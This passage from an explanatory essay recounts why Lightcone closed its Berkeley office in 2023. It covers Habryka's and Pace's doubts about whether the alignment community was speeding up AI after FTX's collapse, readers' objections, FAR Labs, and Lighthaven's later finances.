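The strongest testimonial came from the SERI MATS participant who reported learning more than three times as fast. But the programme also supplied a mentor and fellow students, so the office cannot account for the whole difference, though it put all those people in one building.

In the weeks before he announced the closure, Pace also interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. He asked how closing would affect them, what would make the closure easier and how they thought the wider community was doing. He came away more hopeful about building things for the community, because he had learned of "a number of positive effects that I wasn't aware of".

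He did not say what the effects were. The interviews are weak evidence of how large the benefits were, because people about to lose a free office have some reason to speak well of it. They are better evidence that Lightcone had not been keeping track of the benefits. The manager learned of some of them only when he was about to close the office, though he had been well placed to notice its faults for more than a year.

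Pace also had practical complaints. Lightcone now owned a hotel across town, and he thought he had to spend a large part of each week in any space he ran, so a second site would require a lot of travel and attention from the team. He also found an office hard to experiment with. He might want to encourage new projects or raise the standard of argument, but he had promised people a desk, and his job was then mainly to keep out of their way. Changing an office means changing the routines of everyone who works in it, whereas a bad workshop ends after a few days.

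He would rather have run something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different groups and perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers.

### The decision to close

The team had meant to move the office into the Rose Garden Inn. According to court filings by FTX's bankruptcy estate, Lightcone completed its purchase of the inn on about 4 November 2022. It paid $16.5 million, with a loan from a company owned by Jaan Tallinn.

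A week later FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the best-known effective altruists and had promised to give away his fortune. Customers had rushed to withdraw their deposits, but much of the money was gone because FTX had passed it to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

Habryka had already written a long list of reasons for gloom in October 2022, and several concerned the alignment community's effect on AI development. People who worried about advanced AI seemed to him to have produced a very substantial share of the progress towards it, and hearing about the danger seemed to make people race rather than slow down. One of his examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers had helped to develop. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers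 train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Habryka feared that it made unsafe systems look safe and turned them into products that would draw more money into the field. He concluded that much of the work to build the alignment field and the EA community, including a lot of his own, might be doing net harm.

Habryka also believed that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. A reader who had sorted the field's projects by aim put the share lower, at 10 to 20 per cent. Much of the difference came from whom they counted, as Habryka included the safety researchers at Google DeepMind. One of those researchers agreed that part of the work there had that purpose but called it "pretty wild" to put all of it in that category.

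Habryka said the collapse of FTX substantially strengthened these doubts. He thought the fraud came from habits that were common in the movement, including a casual attitude to honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results. He saw a similar danger in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had close ties to effective altruism. As he understood it, the company planned to build powerful AI so that it would have a say when the technology became dangerous, which would work only if its leaders could be trusted. He wrote that he was only marginally better at judging their character than that of FTX's leaders.

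He also thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had brought advanced AI closer as a result. When a reader asked how much closer, he gave about a 3 per cent chance that it was more than a decade.

Pace announced the closure to members on the office Slack on 26 January 2023. He gave eight weeks' notice, which he thought was enough for the organisations to make new plans and for the SERI MATS mentorships to finish undisturbed. The campus team came to lunch the next day to answer questions, and Pace opened one Slack channel for debating the reasons and another for future plans. According to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page, Pace's and Habryka's messages became public on 15 March, nine days before the office shut. Some of the messages had been written in a hurry, and Habryka stressed that he was not confident about the details.

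### How Pace's reasons differed

Pace shared many of the complaints. He listed FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Centre for Effective Altruism among the main beneficiaries of the community's resources, and did not think their founders had built them on the principles he cared about. He found the alignment field short of new ideas and too quick to treat people as experts. One person who joined the office said their project aimed to find the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, the person admitted knowing little about him and said a colleague often used the phrase.

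But Pace drew a milder conclusion. He later explained that for most of the office's life, including its last six months, he thought the community was worth supporting, and certainly the people in the building. He wanted to stop mainly because he thought Lightcone could do something greater with its time. Habryka, as Pace understood him, doubted whether the office was improving the world at all. Pace's reason would have justified handing the office to somebody else, but Habryka's counted against anyone running it unless they chose much more carefully whom to help.

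### Were these reasons to close an office?

Several readers thought the complaints had little to do with a coworking space. One pointed out that a community can be harmful overall while some of its projects do good, and asked how the Berkeley office would lead to another FTX or another AI company. It seemed to this reader that people at the office thought speeding up AI was bad. The reader also noticed that the messages were almost entirely about possible harms, which could make nearly any project look bad.

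Pace answered that a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics could gain good standing in the community, be given a desk because of it, recruit talented colleagues who hoped to do good, and lead them into something corrupt. He believed that if the office had existed five years earlier, Bankman-Fried could have had a place there just by asking. The reader objected that Bankman-Fried owed his standing to his money. Pace replied that it also came from Bankman-Fried's years in the community, his sophisticated ethical views and the respected people who had agreed to work with him.

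The story is believable, but it is mainly an argument for better admissions. Pace's other reply went further, comparing the office to a well-run department of a large company. If the chief executive is stealing or the product is unethical, the people in that department still contribute to the company, however good their own work is. He expected that whatever he gave the community would keep ending up, indirectly, with organisations like FTX and OpenAI.

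Whether he was right depends on how much of the office's benefit went that way. Lightcone's most direct answer to the objection was that "a huge component" of the office had been causing people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and supporting those companies in other ways. If so, the office was helping to speed up AI, which would explain the closure without any theory about the wider community. But nobody published figures on how many members took such jobs, or how many would have done so anyway. The claim also surprised a reader who built up the alignment field in France, where people worked on alignment or tried to slow the companies down.

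Another objection applied Habryka's argument to people he admired. In the EA Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a former Oxford philosopher noted that Pace had contrasted FTX and Anthropic with organisations such as MIRI and CFAR, which he thought had better values. The philosopher argued that if warnings about AI had mostly sped it up, MIRI and CFAR must bear much of the blame, however good their intentions, because they had done so much of the warning. Habryka could accept most of this, since he counted his own work among the possible harms, but it gives reason to doubt that an office full of the right sort of rationalists would have been safe.

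### FAR Labs and Lighthaven

The office's tenants soon had new space. One reader understood that the organisations there had raised money for new premises within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. FAR opened its own coworking space, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. The closure mainly ended Lightcone's part in supporting the people at the office, and if they were doing harm, it can have prevented very little of that harm.

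In its first call for applications, about six months later, FAR AI reported roughly 30 members and a target of 40 to 50. Most members came from four organisations, and the rest were independent researchers and small teams. The space ran at cost or a slight loss, and FAR AI planned for members to cover the full cost. Its *Programs* page lists free visits of up to four weeks and longer memberships for a fee set to cover running costs, with lunch and dinner daily. This resembles the subsidised but paid-for office that Wentworth had recommended. Lightcone Infrastructure has since claimed that its office "heavily influenced" both FAR Labs and Constellation. The claim comes from a fundraising appeal, but it is easy to believe of FAR Labs, whose founders had worked at Lightcone.

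Lightcone Infrastructure's own staff turned to the hotel, which the organization had been repairing and renovating for several months by June 2023. That autumn they opened it for bookings as Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings. Conferences and retreats paid roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with large discounts for projects the team thought would make the world better.

In early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone was investing so much in what looked like a grander version of the office it had called possibly harmful. Habryka answered that Lighthaven usually charged for its use, mostly hosted events, and had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, whereas the office had given more than 100 people roughly permanent access. He felt good about supporting everyone in the smaller group, but thought it would probably be a mistake to offer the same support to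 all the office's former members. Pace added that the team had never decided that physical spaces were unimportant, and that Lighthaven was close to the festival he had described in 2023.

These differences deal with much of what the two men disliked about running the office. They do less to answer Habryka's deeper worry, because MATS, the programme that filled the office in summer 2022, is a regular Lighthaven customer, and charging it for rooms does not change where its graduates go to work.

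Lighthaven also depends much less on donations than the office did. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the campus had brought in about $3.2 million that year and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest on Tallinn's loan. Donations covered the remaining $400,000, far less than the office had cost its funders each year, though they also had to cover $1 million of interest postponed from 2024. Habryka warned that he expected to shut the organisation down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155. The campus was still open that month, with expected revenue of about $3.5 million for the year but few bookings for the autumn.
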